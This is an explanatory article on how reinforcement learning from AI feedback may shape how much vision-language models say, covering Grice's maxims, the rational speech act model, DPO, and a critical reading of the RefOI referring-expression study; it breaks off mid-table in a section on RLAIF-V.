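# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback and the pragmatics of human conversation

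## Conversational norms and how AI feedback trains a model

Pragmatics is the study of how context shapes what people say and what listeners take them to mean, beyond the literal meaning of their words. In *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022), Fried, Tomlin and colleagues point out that someone who says "it's nice out today" may be inviting a friend for a walk, comparing the weather with yesterday's, or joking if it is pouring.

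Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on the judgements of another AI model. The model in training produces answers, an AI judge compares them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones. Developers adapted RLAIF from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the answers. Human judges have their own sense of how much an answer should include, and their choices may pass some of that on to the model. It is less clear that an AI judge passes on the same sense. A 2025 study suggested that AI feedback had led one vision-language model (a model that takes images and text as input and produces text) to give details the listener did not need for the purpose at hand.

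### Grice's maxims

Most accounts of conversational norms start with the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he treated talk as a cooperative activity, like mending a car with someone. According to his cooperative principle, speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at each stage. He placed four groups of maxims under this principle and gave a parallel from practical life for each.

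- Quantity: give as much information as the current purposes require, and no more. A mechanic who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. A stranger who asks the way to the station wants the turnings and not the history of the street.
- Quality: say what is true, and only what you have evidence for. A cook who asks for sugar does not expect salt, and a colleague who has no idea when the meeting starts should not announce that it starts at three.
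- Relation: be relevant. Someone mixing a cake has no use for a good book, or even for an oven cloth, though the cloth will be welcome later.
- Manner: be clear, orderly and brief. A recipe that lists its steps in the order the cook performs them observes this maxim.

"Be brief" is only one item under Grice's maxim of manner, and he explained it as avoiding *unnecessary* prolixity. The maxim of quantity forbids saying too little as well as too much, and how much is too much depends on the purposes of the exchange. The oven cloth example makes the same point about relation, since an object that is irrelevant now may be useful later. Grice was unsure that he needed the rule against excess information, because excess might only waste time. But he noted that it can also raise side issues and mislead hearers who assume that the extra detail has a point. He also suspected that the maxim of relevance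 would prevent excess by itself. If he was right, an over-elaborate answer is at fault for including detail irrelevant to what the listener is trying to do, and word count is only a rough measure of that.

Experiments on question answering support this reading. In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023) gave people short scenes, such as a customer asking "Do you have iced tea?" in a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. A plain "no" answers the question, but participants' favourite reply also offered the alternative that best suited the customer, the iced coffee. In a second experiment, the alternatives stayed the same but the reason for asking changed, and participants changed what they offered. They gave a bare "no" in 8% of replies and listed every alternative in 3%. Without an example to follow, GPT-3 listed every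 alternative in 42% of replies and never gave a bare "no". One worked example that explained the reasoning reduced the 42% to 9%. GPT-3 is long superseded, so these figures are weak evidence about current models, but the design is still useful because the answer people preferred was neither the shortest nor the longest and depended on the asker's goal.

The café task concerns production, or choosing a suitable thing to say, which is a separate skill from understanding implied meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006) describes a colleague who answers an invitation to lunch with "I have a one o'clock class I'm not prepared for". The listener has to infer that the colleague is declining. A model could interpret such refusals perfectly and still list the whole drinks menu in the café task. The two skills also need different tests. Fried and colleagues explain that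 researchers can score a listener by whether it picks the right object or meaning, whereas a speaker's success depends on how someone else interprets its words.

### The rational speech act model

Attempts to program the maxims directly have struggled because the maxims overlap and leave a good deal unspecified. The rational speech act model replaces them with a single quantity that the speaker tries to make large. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe a speaker who gains by informing the listener and pays for the effort of speaking. In the form that Degen (2023) gives in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, with the target standing for the intended meaning:

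utility of a phrase = ln P(listener picks the target | phrase) − cost of the phrase

The listener is deliberately simple. It rules out every object the phrase does not fit and picks at random from the rest, with equal probability. The logarithm is zero when the listener is certain to pick correctly and negative otherwise.

Suppose a speaker sees a red mug, a blue mug and a red plate, wants the red mug, and loses 0.1 in utility for each word used. "Mug" leaves two candidates, so its utility is ln 0.5 − 0.1, or about −0.79. "Red mug" leaves one, so its utility is ln 1 − 0.2, or −0.2. "Large red ceramic mug with a handle" also leaves one, but its seven words lower its utility to −0.7.

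| Phrase | Blue mug in view | Blue mug gone | Blue mug in view, words free |
|---|---|---|---|
| mug | −0.79 | −0.10 | −0.69 |
| red mug | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| large red ceramic mug with a handle | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0 |

With both mugs in view, "red mug" scores highest. Without the blue mug, plain "mug" scores highest, at −0.10, although the target and the words are the same. At this per-word penalty, the long phrase still scores higher than an ambiguous "mug", because a 50% chance of choosing the wrong mug lowers the score as much as nearly seven words do. With no penalty, "red mug" and the long phrase tie at zero, so a reward that counts only whether the listener finds the object gives a speaker no reason to be brief.

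Speakers in the model choose each phrase with probability proportional to exp(α × utility), so they don't always choose the best one. A higher α makes them pick the better option more reliably. With only these three phrases to choose from and both mugs in view, a speaker with α = 1 says "red mug" about 46% of the time, and one with α = 10 about 99%. Degen maps the model's terms onto Grice's maxims. The information term corresponds to quantity and, to some extent, relation. The cost term corresponds to the part of manner that favours low-effort utterances, and the model captures quality because the simple listener never accepts a false description.

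Speakers often add words that would be wasteful under this basic version. *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which people say "the small blue pin" where "the small pin" would do. In one set of studies, redundant colour words appeared in 4–10% of descriptions of uniform scenes and in more than a quarter of descriptions of varied ones. Speakers almost always mention a lone banana's colour if it is blue, but not if it is yellow. Degen and colleagues suggest that words fit objects better or worse, rather than being simply true or false of them, so an extra word can make a mistake less likely. If "small pin" leads the listener to the right pin 80% of the time and "small blue pin" does so 95% of the time, the longer phrase scores higher (−0.35 against −0.42), even after the penalty for the third word. A researcher who counts every unnecessary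 adjective as over-elaboration will therefore count ordinary human speech as over-elaborate.

Goodman and Frank refine relevance further by crediting the speaker only for information about the topic at hand. Calling a mug "ceramic" earns no credit when the listener wants to know which object to fetch, but it may be the only word that matters when the listener wants to know whether the mug can go in the microwave.

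The same model also describes understanding when it is run in the other direction. Degen gives the example "Alex ate some of the cookies", where there were four cookies and each number eaten was equally likely beforehand. If "some" is taken literally, there is a 25% chance that Alex ate all four. A listener who reasons that the speaker would probably have said "all" if Alex had eaten all four lowers that chance to about 6%. The theory therefore covers both speaking and understanding, but it doesn't guarantee that a system trained on one will acquire the other.

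### Preference training

None of this machinery appears in the standard methods for training a language model on preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence, which begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Developers then sample two answers to the same question from the resulting model, and a judge picks the better one. Tens of thousands of these comparisons make up the training data.

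The next step turns comparisons into scores. A reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a small addition that outputs a single number, reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score r. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, links the scores to the judge's choices:

P(answer A beats answer B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training minimises −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over the comparisons. If the preferred answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the training step pushes the scores towards the right order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, and the reward model has no access to the judge's reasons. If longer answers tend to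 win, the model can learn to reward length even if the judge preferred those answers for other reasons.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

maximise: average score − β × (drift from the starting model)

Drift here means the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

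This objective has an exact solution. The best model gives each answer its probability under the starting model, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This closely resembles the rational speech act speaker, with 1/β in the role of α, and *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* (Teneggi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents both in the same notation. If the score were the utility from the mug example, preference training would produce a pragmatic speaker whose choices also depended on how likely the starting model was to give each answer. In ordinary preference training, the score represents a judge's opinion of the answer, so it penalizes unnecessary words only if the judge tends to prefer answers without them.

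The solution also shows how training can amplify a slight preference in the judge. Suppose the starting model produces "red mug" three times as often as the long phrase. If the reward model scores the two equally, the ratio stays at three to one, so the model keeps its existing tendency toward the shorter phrase. If the long phrase scores just 0.2 higher and β is 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. The fully trained model would then produce the long phrase about five times for every two uses of "red mug".

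Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution so that an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the question. Because Bradley-Terry uses differences, that last term cancels. Writing π for the model in training, π₀ for the starting model, w for the preferred answer and l for the rejected one, each to the same question, the loss for one comparison is

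−log σ( β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger effect when the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that DPO keeps the drift penalty implicitly, through the starting model. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, so the judge never rates the new answers the model starts to produce during training.

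### An AI in the judge's place

In RLAIF, a model, not a person, compares the answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Constitutional AI*, a project at the AI company Anthropic to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution". In a supervised stage, a model criticised and revised its own answers using those principles, and the researchers then trained a fresh model on the revisions. In the feedback stage, they sampled two answers to each of a large set of provocative prompts. A feedback model was given the conversation, one of 16 principles drawn at random and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). The probabilities it assigned to "A" and "B" became the label, so the data showed when the two answers were nearly tied.

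The rest of the procedure was the same as in RLHF. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Models that had trained too long began to add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to their responses to most provocative prompts, including a question about whether white people are superior to other races. This breaks the maxim of relation, because the models gave nearly every listener a phrase that suits only some. The researchers attributed the habit to over-training against the preference model, and rewording the principles seemed to help. They made no comparison that could show whether the AI labels, rather than the human ones, caused it.

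Later work extended AI labels to general response quality. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, gave a general-purpose model a text and two candidate responses and asked which was better. They presented each pair in both orders because an answer's position can affect the choice. They also tried a variant without a reward model, in which the AI judge scores each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. Other developers use AI comparisons directly in DPO. This practice is also called RLAIF, although it is not strictly reinforcement learning.

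Much of the appeal of AI feedback is its low cost. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, puts a human comparison at a dollar or more as of 2026 and an AI comparison at under a cent. He describes human labels as noisy but low in bias, and AI labels as less noisy but more biased. Bias is the more worrying error for conversational norms, because random mistakes about how much to say largely cancel over thousands of comparisons, while a consistent preference for detail adds up. Whether AI judges have this preference is an empirical question, but a developer can counter it by writing the maxim of quantity into the judge's instructions. Lambert reproduces a scoring checklist for an AI judge in which one of ten items rewards leaving out unnecessary or irrelevant detail. The judge must still work out what a particular listener finds unnecessary, and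 it can do that only if the prompt shows who the listener is and what they want. Teneggi and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis in clinical terms, which a doctor may follow but a patient may not.

### Three senses of "capturing" pragmatics

The claim that AI feedback does or does not capture human pragmatics can mean three things, and each calls for different evidence.

*Judge agreement* means that the AI judge's verdicts match people's in context. Shown the two mugs and the plate, the judge should prefer "red mug" to the seven-word phrase when people do, and its preference should shift when the blue mug is removed. Lee and colleagues report a general measure of agreement, the share of pairs on which the AI's choice matches the human one. A high share can still be misleading, because a judge that agrees with people on nine pairs in ten may wrongly favour the longer answer on every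 one of the rest, and the model will learn that tendency in training.

*Speaker adaptation* means that the trained model varies its speech with context as people do. Researchers can test for it by changing the scene or the asker's goal, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the wording changes to suit, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did with their drinks examples. Measuring average length is not enough, because a model that says "red mug" in every scene may match the human average without adapting to context.

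*Listener benefit* means that real listeners find the right object more often, sooner or with less effort. Fried and colleagues regard success and efficiency with real people as the ultimate goal. As a rough substitute, they accept a listener model, which reads a description and picks out an object, preferably a model unlike the system under test. Benefit and human likeness can differ, because people speak under time pressure and with limited attention, and a model that was slightly more explicit than they are might help its listeners more. Human raters' verdicts do not measure benefit either, because a rater who compares two descriptions on a screen already knows which mug the speaker meant and needs little effort to read the extra words.

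## The referring-expression study that raised the question

The suggestion that AI feedback makes a model over-elaborate comes from Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*. They studied referring expressions, phrases meant to let a listener pick out one object, such as "the mug on the left". Producing them is a convenient task for studying pragmatics because the speaker always has the same purpose and the listener either finds the object or does not. Ma and colleagues criticize earlier evaluations for reducing the task to captioning, because a model earned credit for describing the marked object accurately even if the description also fitted other objects in the picture.

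### The RefOI test

Ma and colleagues' dataset, RefOI, has 1,485 photographs, each with one target object. They took the photographs from Open Images, a public collection, and avoided COCO, an older one, because developers commonly train vision-language models on COCO and a model might already have seen the test pictures. Of the targets, 744 belong to classes that COCO labels, such as dogs and pizzas, and 741 belong to classes that it lacks, such as penguins and washing machines. In about two thirds of the pictures, there is at least one other object of the target's class, so a bare noun won't identify the target.

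Each picture in RefOI comes with five human expressions, three typed and two spoken. The annotators saw a box around the target and had to describe the target precisely enough for someone else to find it in the unmarked image. Ma and colleagues wanted both speech and writing because writers can plan and revise, while speakers compose as they go. Only four annotators produced the expressions, so the human standard reflects the habits of a few trained people.

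The models date from 2023 and 2024. Ma and colleagues sort them by training:

- supervised fine-tuning only: the LLaVA models and InternLM-XComposer2 ("XComposer"), all open models
- supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning: MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 ("MiniCPM-V"), an open model with 8 billion parameters
- special training to link phrases with image regions: GLaMM and CogVLM-Grounding
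- closed commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4o

They list the LLaVA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. A third LLaVA model, with 34 billion, appears only in the results and presumably belongs in the same group.

For most of the models, a thin red box marked the target. The ten default prompts asked for a description that would let another person tell the object from everything else in the image. Some added that the person should find it "without hesitation" or "with certainty". The ten brief prompts asked for the fewest words that would still identify the object. The rational speech act model predicts long descriptions from the default wording, which stresses avoiding mistakes and doesn't mention brevity. But people given a similar instruction described the same objects briefly.

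Human listeners then saw each image without the box and read one description. They could click on the object they thought it described, report that several objects fitted, or report that none did. A click counted as correct if it landed on the target. When a description identified the object, annotators marked the stretches of text that helped them find it. Ma and colleagues call the remaining words irrelevant and report them as a percentage of the total.

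### Saying too much and too little

Listeners found the target from 92.2% of the spoken human expressions and 89.3% of the written ones. GPT-4o was the best model under default prompts, at 59.8%, followed by XComposer at 52.2%. With a sample of 1,485 pictures, each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so MiniCPM-V, at 45.1%, was about level with LLaVA-34B, at 46.5%.

Most of the gap between people and models comes from pictures with several objects of the same class. The next table gives the percentage of targets that listeners found from default descriptions.

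| Speaker | Target is the only one of its class | Others of its class in view |
|---|---|---|
| People, speaking | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 48.1 |
| XComposer | 81.7 | 37.6 |
| LLaVA-34B | 81.1 | 29.4 |
| MiniCPM-V | 82.7 | 26.5 |

The models could evidently recognise and name the objects, but they failed when they had to work out what set one object apart from its neighbours. MiniCPM-V's default descriptions left listeners with several candidates 34.6% of the time and sent them to the wrong object another 15.8% of the time. These descriptions were also full of unneeded detail, though that alone would not have stopped listeners from finding the object. The model broke Grice's maxim of quantity in both directions, by saying more than listeners needed and by leaving out details that would have identified the object.

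Automatic scores largely did not reflect this. CogVLM-Grounding scored best or nearly best on most measures of overlap with human wording, yet under brief prompts its descriptions led people to the target only 33.5% of the time. When Ma and colleagues used the same model as a listener, it found the target from only 63.7% of the written human expressions, compared with 89.3% for people. Across the models' descriptions, its results matched people's in roughly two thirds of cases. Some overlap measures penalise short text. BLEU, which compares word sequences with a reference, penalises "cookie" when the reference is "largest cookie", even if there is only one cookie to find.

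### Which attribute speakers choose

Photographs differ in too many ways to show why a speaker mentions colour in one and position in another, so Ma and colleagues drew 625 simple images, each containing a target square and one other shape. The target was the same in every image, while the other shape varied in five steps on each of four features: size, shade, roundness of the corners and direction from the target. Participants picked the most intuitive of four descriptions, "the smaller one", "the lighter one", "the left one" and "the square one". The researchers measured the probability that the models assigned to each phrase.

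People chose a feature more often as it became more conspicuous. When the other shape was much larger, they were much more likely to call the target "the smaller one". The probabilities from the LLaVA models changed far less. At the lowest step for size, the two shapes are equally big and "the smaller one" doesn't tell them apart, so a speaker who adapts to the scene should stop using the phrase. These results are direct evidence on speaker adaptation. Ma and colleagues plot results only for the three LLaVA models, which had no AI feedback, so the insensitivity to context appeared without it.

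People also tended to describe objects by position. They slightly preferred "left" to "smaller" when either word would identify the object, and in the photographs they relied heavily on phrases such as "the third biscuit from the bottom up", while the models tended to combine colours, shapes and other visual features. One possible reason is the captions that models learn from. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, searched training collections for spatial terms such as "right of" and checked samples by hand. They estimate that real spatial descriptions appear in 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of billions of images from the web, and in 4.7% of the training text for LLaVA-1.5. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions.

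Their explanation is Gricean. Someone who captions a photograph of two pets has no listener who needs to tell them apart, so "a cat and a dog" is enough, and "a cat to the left of a dog" would suggest that the arrangement mattered. A model trained on millions of such captions gets few examples that use position to tell things apart, so it does not learn to mention position in a task where that is often the shortest way to identify something. Kamath and colleagues did not test referring expressions, so applying their explanation to RefOI is an inference, but it explains the neglect of location without invoking preference training.

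### The suggestion about AI feedback

Ma and colleagues address AI feedback in two sentences of their discussion of conciseness. They write that over-elaboration is especially evident in models aligned by reinforcement learning, and they name MiniCPM-V, which they say frequently gives all available details. They add that the tendency "may arise" because reinforcement learning from AI feedback "does not accurately capture the subtleties of human pragmatics". They do not test this explanation, but their results, given here in per cent, can be used to check whether MiniCPM-V over-elaborates more than models without reinforcement learning.

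| Speaker | Irrelevant words, default | Irrelevant words, brief | Target found, default | Target found, brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V | 92.97 | 72.87 | 45.12 | 45.79 |
| LLaVA-34B | 92.90 | 56.11 | 46.53 | 36.77 |
| XComposer | 92.81 | 80.36 | 52.19 | 51.65 |
| LLaVA-13B | 91.85 | 49.65 | 46.40 | 32.53 |
| GPT-4o | 89.81 | 52.75 | 59.80 | 51.72 |
| LLaVA-7B | 87.30 | 41.95 | 39.46 | 30.57 |
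| GLaMM | 74.68 | 70.52 | 3.84 | 4.85 |
| CogVLM-Grounding | 26.39 | 29.88 | 26.67 | 33.53 |
| People, writing | 7.29 | – | 89.29 | – |

Under default prompts MiniCPM-V comes first, but only by 0.07 percentage points over LLaVA-34B and 0.16 over XComposer, which are differences too small to be meaningful. Neither of those two models was trained with reinforcement learning, so if AI feedback caused MiniCPM-V's excess, something else must have caused a nearly equal excess in them.

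The results from the brief prompts best support the suggestion. All three LLaVA models cut their irrelevant words to between 42% and 56%, while MiniCPM-V stayed at 73%, so it responded less to a direct request for fewer words. But XComposer stayed even higher, at 80%. Brevity also made the LLaVA models less accurate, with LLaVA-34B losing almost 10 points and LLaVA-13B almost 14. Accuracy barely changed for MiniCPM-V and XComposer, which kept more of their irrelevant words. Only one of these two models had AI feedback, so the table gives no reason to attribute either result to it.

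Near the top of the scale, the percentages also change little as descriptions get longer. Suppose a listener needs four words to find an object. A 50-word description that contains them is 92% irrelevant, and a 100-word description is 96% irrelevant. One model could therefore be much wordier than another and still have a similar percentage in the default column.

A second difficulty is that Ma and colleagues could mark helpful words only in descriptions that worked, and each model succeeded on different pictures. Based on their accuracy figures, about 60% of MiniCPM-V's successes in the default condition came from pictures with a single object of the target's class, compared with about a third for human speakers. In such pictures a bare noun is often enough to identify the target, so nearly every other word in the description counts as irrelevant. This makes the gap between models and people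 look somewhat larger than it would on a common set of pictures, but the gap is far too wide for this to explain all of it.

Many of the models' answers also begin with the stock opening "The object in the red box is a", eight words that don't help a listener who can't see the red box. The opening hardly matters in a long description, but it can make up a large part of a short one. Some of the difference between models under brief prompts may be due to whether they dropped it.

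### Lengths and examples

Word counts would avoid the ceiling problem. The appendix plots the distribution of lengths for every model, separately for successes and failures, but gives no averages. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026), which tested new training methods on RefOI and an older dataset, gives a sense of scale. Across its four test sets, human expressions averaged 3.4 words, while those from Molmo, an open model, averaged 15.4 before the new training.

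The appendix prints three full sets of answers, for a cupcake, a biscuit with a smiling face and a New York taxi. Their word counts are as follows.

| Speaker | Cupcake | Biscuit | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V | 53 | 55 | 73 |
| LLaVA-34B | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| XComposer | 14 | 73 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 48 | 64 |
| People | 4–8 | 3–7 | 7–9 |

MiniCPM-V doesn't appear wordier than LLaVA-34B in these three examples, though three are too few to settle the question. The two models differ more in the kind of padding they use. LLaVA-34B explained that a cooling rack lets air circulate so that baked goods don't go soggy. MiniCPM-V addressed the listener's task, telling them to look for a "distinctively curved smile", unlike the "more rounded smiles" of the other biscuits. The contrast is phrased helpfully but would be hard to use, because the other biscuits are smiling too. For the taxi, one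 person wrote "the taxi nearest to the purple bus", while MiniCPM-V supplied a licence number and a remark about the city's iconic fleet. The two smaller LLaVA models described the bus.

Preference training may have taught MiniCPM-V to sound as if it were distinguishing the object, and a judge who reads descriptions without trying to use them might well reward that. This is speculation from a handful of answers. The feedback that Ma and colleagues cite was meant to make descriptions more trustworthy, and they do not analyze what it rewarded.

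### What a controlled test would need

Ma and colleagues did not compare any model before and after AI feedback. MiniCPM-V and LLaVA-34B differ in preference training, underlying language model, size and fine-tuning data, and any of these could affect how much text a model produces. With only one model in the reinforcement-learning group, there is no way to separate these effects.

A controlled test would start with three copies of one fine-tuned model. The experimenters would leave the first unchanged, train the second on an AI judge's preferences, and train the third on human preferences between the same pairs of answers, using the same method for the same length of time. If the second copy became wordier than the first, AI feedback would have changed the model. Only a comparison with the third could show that it mattered whether the feedback came from an AI, because human preferences might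 lengthen answers just as much. A fourth copy, trained on AI preferences between answers of equal length, would help show whether the change came from the judge's preference for longer answers or from something else in its judgements. Because a small bias in a reward can grow during training, the experimenters would also want several runs of each kind and more than one starting model.

With a few changes, RefOI would be a good test for the copies. Annotators should mark useful and useless words in every description, including those that failed, and set aside formulaic phrases copied from the prompt. The results should include word counts and the time listeners took. Most importantly, the scenes should come in matched pairs that differ only in whether a similar object sits beside the target, to distinguish descriptions that adapt to the scene from those that are just short.

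### Whether long descriptions are simply informative

A 55-word description might contain a lot of accurate information, in which case it would be unfair to call it over-elaborate. *When More Words Say Less* (Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss, 2026) makes it possible to check this because it measures length and information separately. It counts a description as more specific when it is true of fewer possible images. "Small red chair" is more specific than "red chair", while "a chair which can be seen to be red in colour" is longer but no more specific.

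To separate the two, they took 5,000 COCO photographs and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the human captions in two ways. A *verbose* version restated one caption in more words. For example, "There are three girls playing a video game together" became a sentence that began "In the current situation, there are a total of three girls". A *composite* version merged the details from all five human captions of the photograph, which made it longer by adding content. GPT-4o-mini also described each image from scratch.

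They then scored specificity with CLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches an image. For each description, they ranked all 5,000 photographs by this rating and noted the position of the right one, which would ideally be first. On average, the right photograph came 8th for the model's own descriptions, 12th for the composites, 27th for the original captions and 34th for the verbose versions. New details made descriptions much more specific, but padding did not. The composite, original and verbose versions stayed in the same order after a statistical adjustment for length. Longer texts tended to be more specific than shorter ones of the same type only among the original human captions.

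Thirty participants then compared thirty pairs of descriptions each, choosing from each pair the one they would rather receive if they could not see the image. They preferred the composites both to the original captions and to verbose versions of matched length. Because raters often use length as a shortcut, Kapur and colleagues had warned them that a long description might contain less information than a short one and asked them to take this into account. The result shows that people can value content over length when reminded of the difference, but not that they do so unprompted, which is closer to the situation of someone labelling comparisons for RLHF.

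In the last experiment, asking GPT-4o-mini to be "as concise as possible" shortened its descriptions and made them slightly *more* specific. Descriptions written under a 200-character limit were less specific than the concise ones, even after adjusting for length. Kapur and colleagues suggest that a model told to be concise chooses what to keep, while a fixed cap may cut content arbitrarily. This is a reason to be wary of a flat length penalty in preference training, because it might remove useful words along with the padding.

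The effect should be interpreted cautiously, though. In one of the study's printed examples, the description of a living room went from about 118 words to 98 when the model was asked to be concise, and to 37 under the cap. The request for concision therefore shortened the text only slightly, and the comparison with the cap depends heavily on the statistical adjustment. CLIP also accepts only short texts, so the researchers had to exclude the longest descriptions, where padding might be worst.

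These findings are only a partial defense of the models in RefOI. They show that length alone is not a fault, and that the model's own long descriptions were the most specific of all. But Kapur and colleagues measured whether a description picks one photograph out of 5,000, mostly of unrelated scenes. A RefOI listener already has the photograph and needs to find one object in it. "A cupcake with yellow frosting and sprinkles around its base" would identify the right photograph among thousands, but if that photograph shows a tray of yellow cupcakes, the listener still wouldn't know which one is meant. Kapur and colleagues also say explicitly that their measure ignores relevance. Mentioning a red roof in the background can raise a description's score whether or not the reader cares about the house. In RefOI the purpose is known and the annotators judged relevance to it, so it is fair to call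 the extra words there over-elaboration, even when they are true and specific.

Other readers may welcome the same words. A blind person who asks what is on the table can't see the cupcake's frosting, and may want the colours, the decoration and the tray described. A sighted person who wants to know which cake to pick up needs only "the one at the back". The participants in the preference test could see the images and had to imagine that they couldn't, so their choices are an uncertain guide to what blind readers want. Blind readers also differ in what they want, because someone shopping for a coat and someone skimming a news page need different details from a photograph of a coat. A judge that always rewards detail, or always rewards brevity, would serve some of these people well and others badly.

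### Newer models

The RefOI models are two or more years old. Later models are far more capable, but their descriptions are still too long. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, gave GPT-5.2 a task that psychologists have long used with people. A director describes 12 baskets in order, a matcher finds them among 16, and the pair does this for four rounds. Baskets suit the task because they have no ready names. Human pairs began at about 80% accuracy and rose above 90%, while using about 75 fewer words each round as they replaced long descriptions with agreed labels. GPT-5.2 pairs used about three times as many words as people in the first round and didn't cut down afterwards. Their accuracy fell from 92% to 77%.

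When GPT-5.2 directed a human matcher, the pair used twice as many words as two people did. Accuracy started at 85% and dropped by about 15 points a round, partly because the model began to describe baskets in the wrong order, which is a failure to keep track rather than a failure of pragmatics. The main experiment ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off. In one or two trial runs at each higher reasoning setting, accuracy held up better, but the pairs remained wordy. Equally small trials that paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 also produced long descriptions.

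Ma and colleagues also tried adding a full statement of Grice's maxims, including his example of the four screws, to GPT-4o's brief prompt. Listeners found the target more often (63.5%, up from 51.7%), but the share of irrelevant words in the descriptions also rose, from 53% to 62%. Telling the model to think step by step had much the same effect.

Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, found a similar limit in newer models. They ran the basket task for five rounds between two copies of GPT-5.2 or two of GPT-5.5. When the prompt included the Gricean advice to be informative but concise, GPT-5.2 pairs averaged 1,251 words a round and GPT-5.5 pairs averaged 710, with only modest reductions over time. Explicitly instructing the models to shorten their descriptions from round to round and reuse earlier wording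 cut the word counts by 63% and 76%. By the fifth round under this prompt, GPT-5.5 was using labels such as "rect picnic", and accuracy was 97.5%.

The two prompts differed in other ways, including the output format, so the demand for brevity may not explain the whole effect. Still, the newer models could clearly produce short expressions that worked, but they failed to infer from the situation that brevity was called for.

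Long descriptions may also suit other models better than people. In *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), models acting as matchers tended to ask fewer questions when GPT-5.4 had written the descriptions than when people had, although the human descriptions were informative enough for human matchers. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (2025), Tan, Prystawski and colleagues tested how well four open models could match abstract shapes to descriptions that people had given one another. Without the earlier conversation, the models scored slightly above chance and far below people who also lacked it. With the relevant history, they reached about 80%. If a developer uses such a model to judge descriptions, it may rate a phrase that is clear to people as inadequate and a longer one as better.

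None of these newer experiments isolates the effect of AI feedback either. They compare finished models with people, or one prompt with another. OpenAI has not published enough about how it trained the GPT-5 models for anyone to attribute their wordiness to a particular stage. The evidence is better for MiniCPM-V, because its developers described the feedback they used and released the model openly.

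## What the AI feedback behind MiniCPM-V rewarded

MiniCPM-V's developers used AI feedback to correct hallucination rather than wordiness. Vision-language models often hallucinate, meaning that they describe things that are not in the picture. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *MiniCPM-V* that this is risky in autonomous driving and in assistance for people with impaired vision. They used a method from *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), in which openly available models check one another's descriptions for errors.

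### From an answer to a score

RLAIF-V never asks the AI judge which of two answers is better. It builds the preference out of many small factual checks.

1. The model in training answers the same prompt about the same image several times, with only the random sampling changed.
2. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims, leaving out opinions.
3. It rewrites each claim as a yes-or-no question, so that "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
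4. A labelling model looks at the image and gives a probability to "yes" and to "no". If "no" is more probable, the claim counts as rejected.
5. The answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims.
6. Two answers form a training pair only if their scores differ, and the one with the higher score becomes the preferred answer.
7. DPO trains the model on these pairs. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

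Yu and colleagues ran four rounds with 4,000 prompts in each, so the judge also rated answers from partly trained models, which does not happen in basic DPO.

Because the first step draws both answers in a pair from the same model and prompt, they tend to share vocabulary, structure and approximate length, and accuracy is one of the few remaining differences. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the preferred answers with ones that human annotators had written or corrected. The human text was more accurate, but the resulting model put invented objects in 25.7% of its descriptions, compared with 10.1% when both answers were the model's own. The researchers suspect that the model learned superficial features of the human writing instead of its accuracy.

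### Truth without relevance

Suppose someone shows a model a photograph of a red mug on a wooden table, with a blue mug and a red plate nearby, and asks what the red mug is standing on. The model gives four answers.

| Answer | Claims | Rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A wooden table." | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "A wooden table", then four true remarks about the mugs and the plate | 5 | 0 | 0 |
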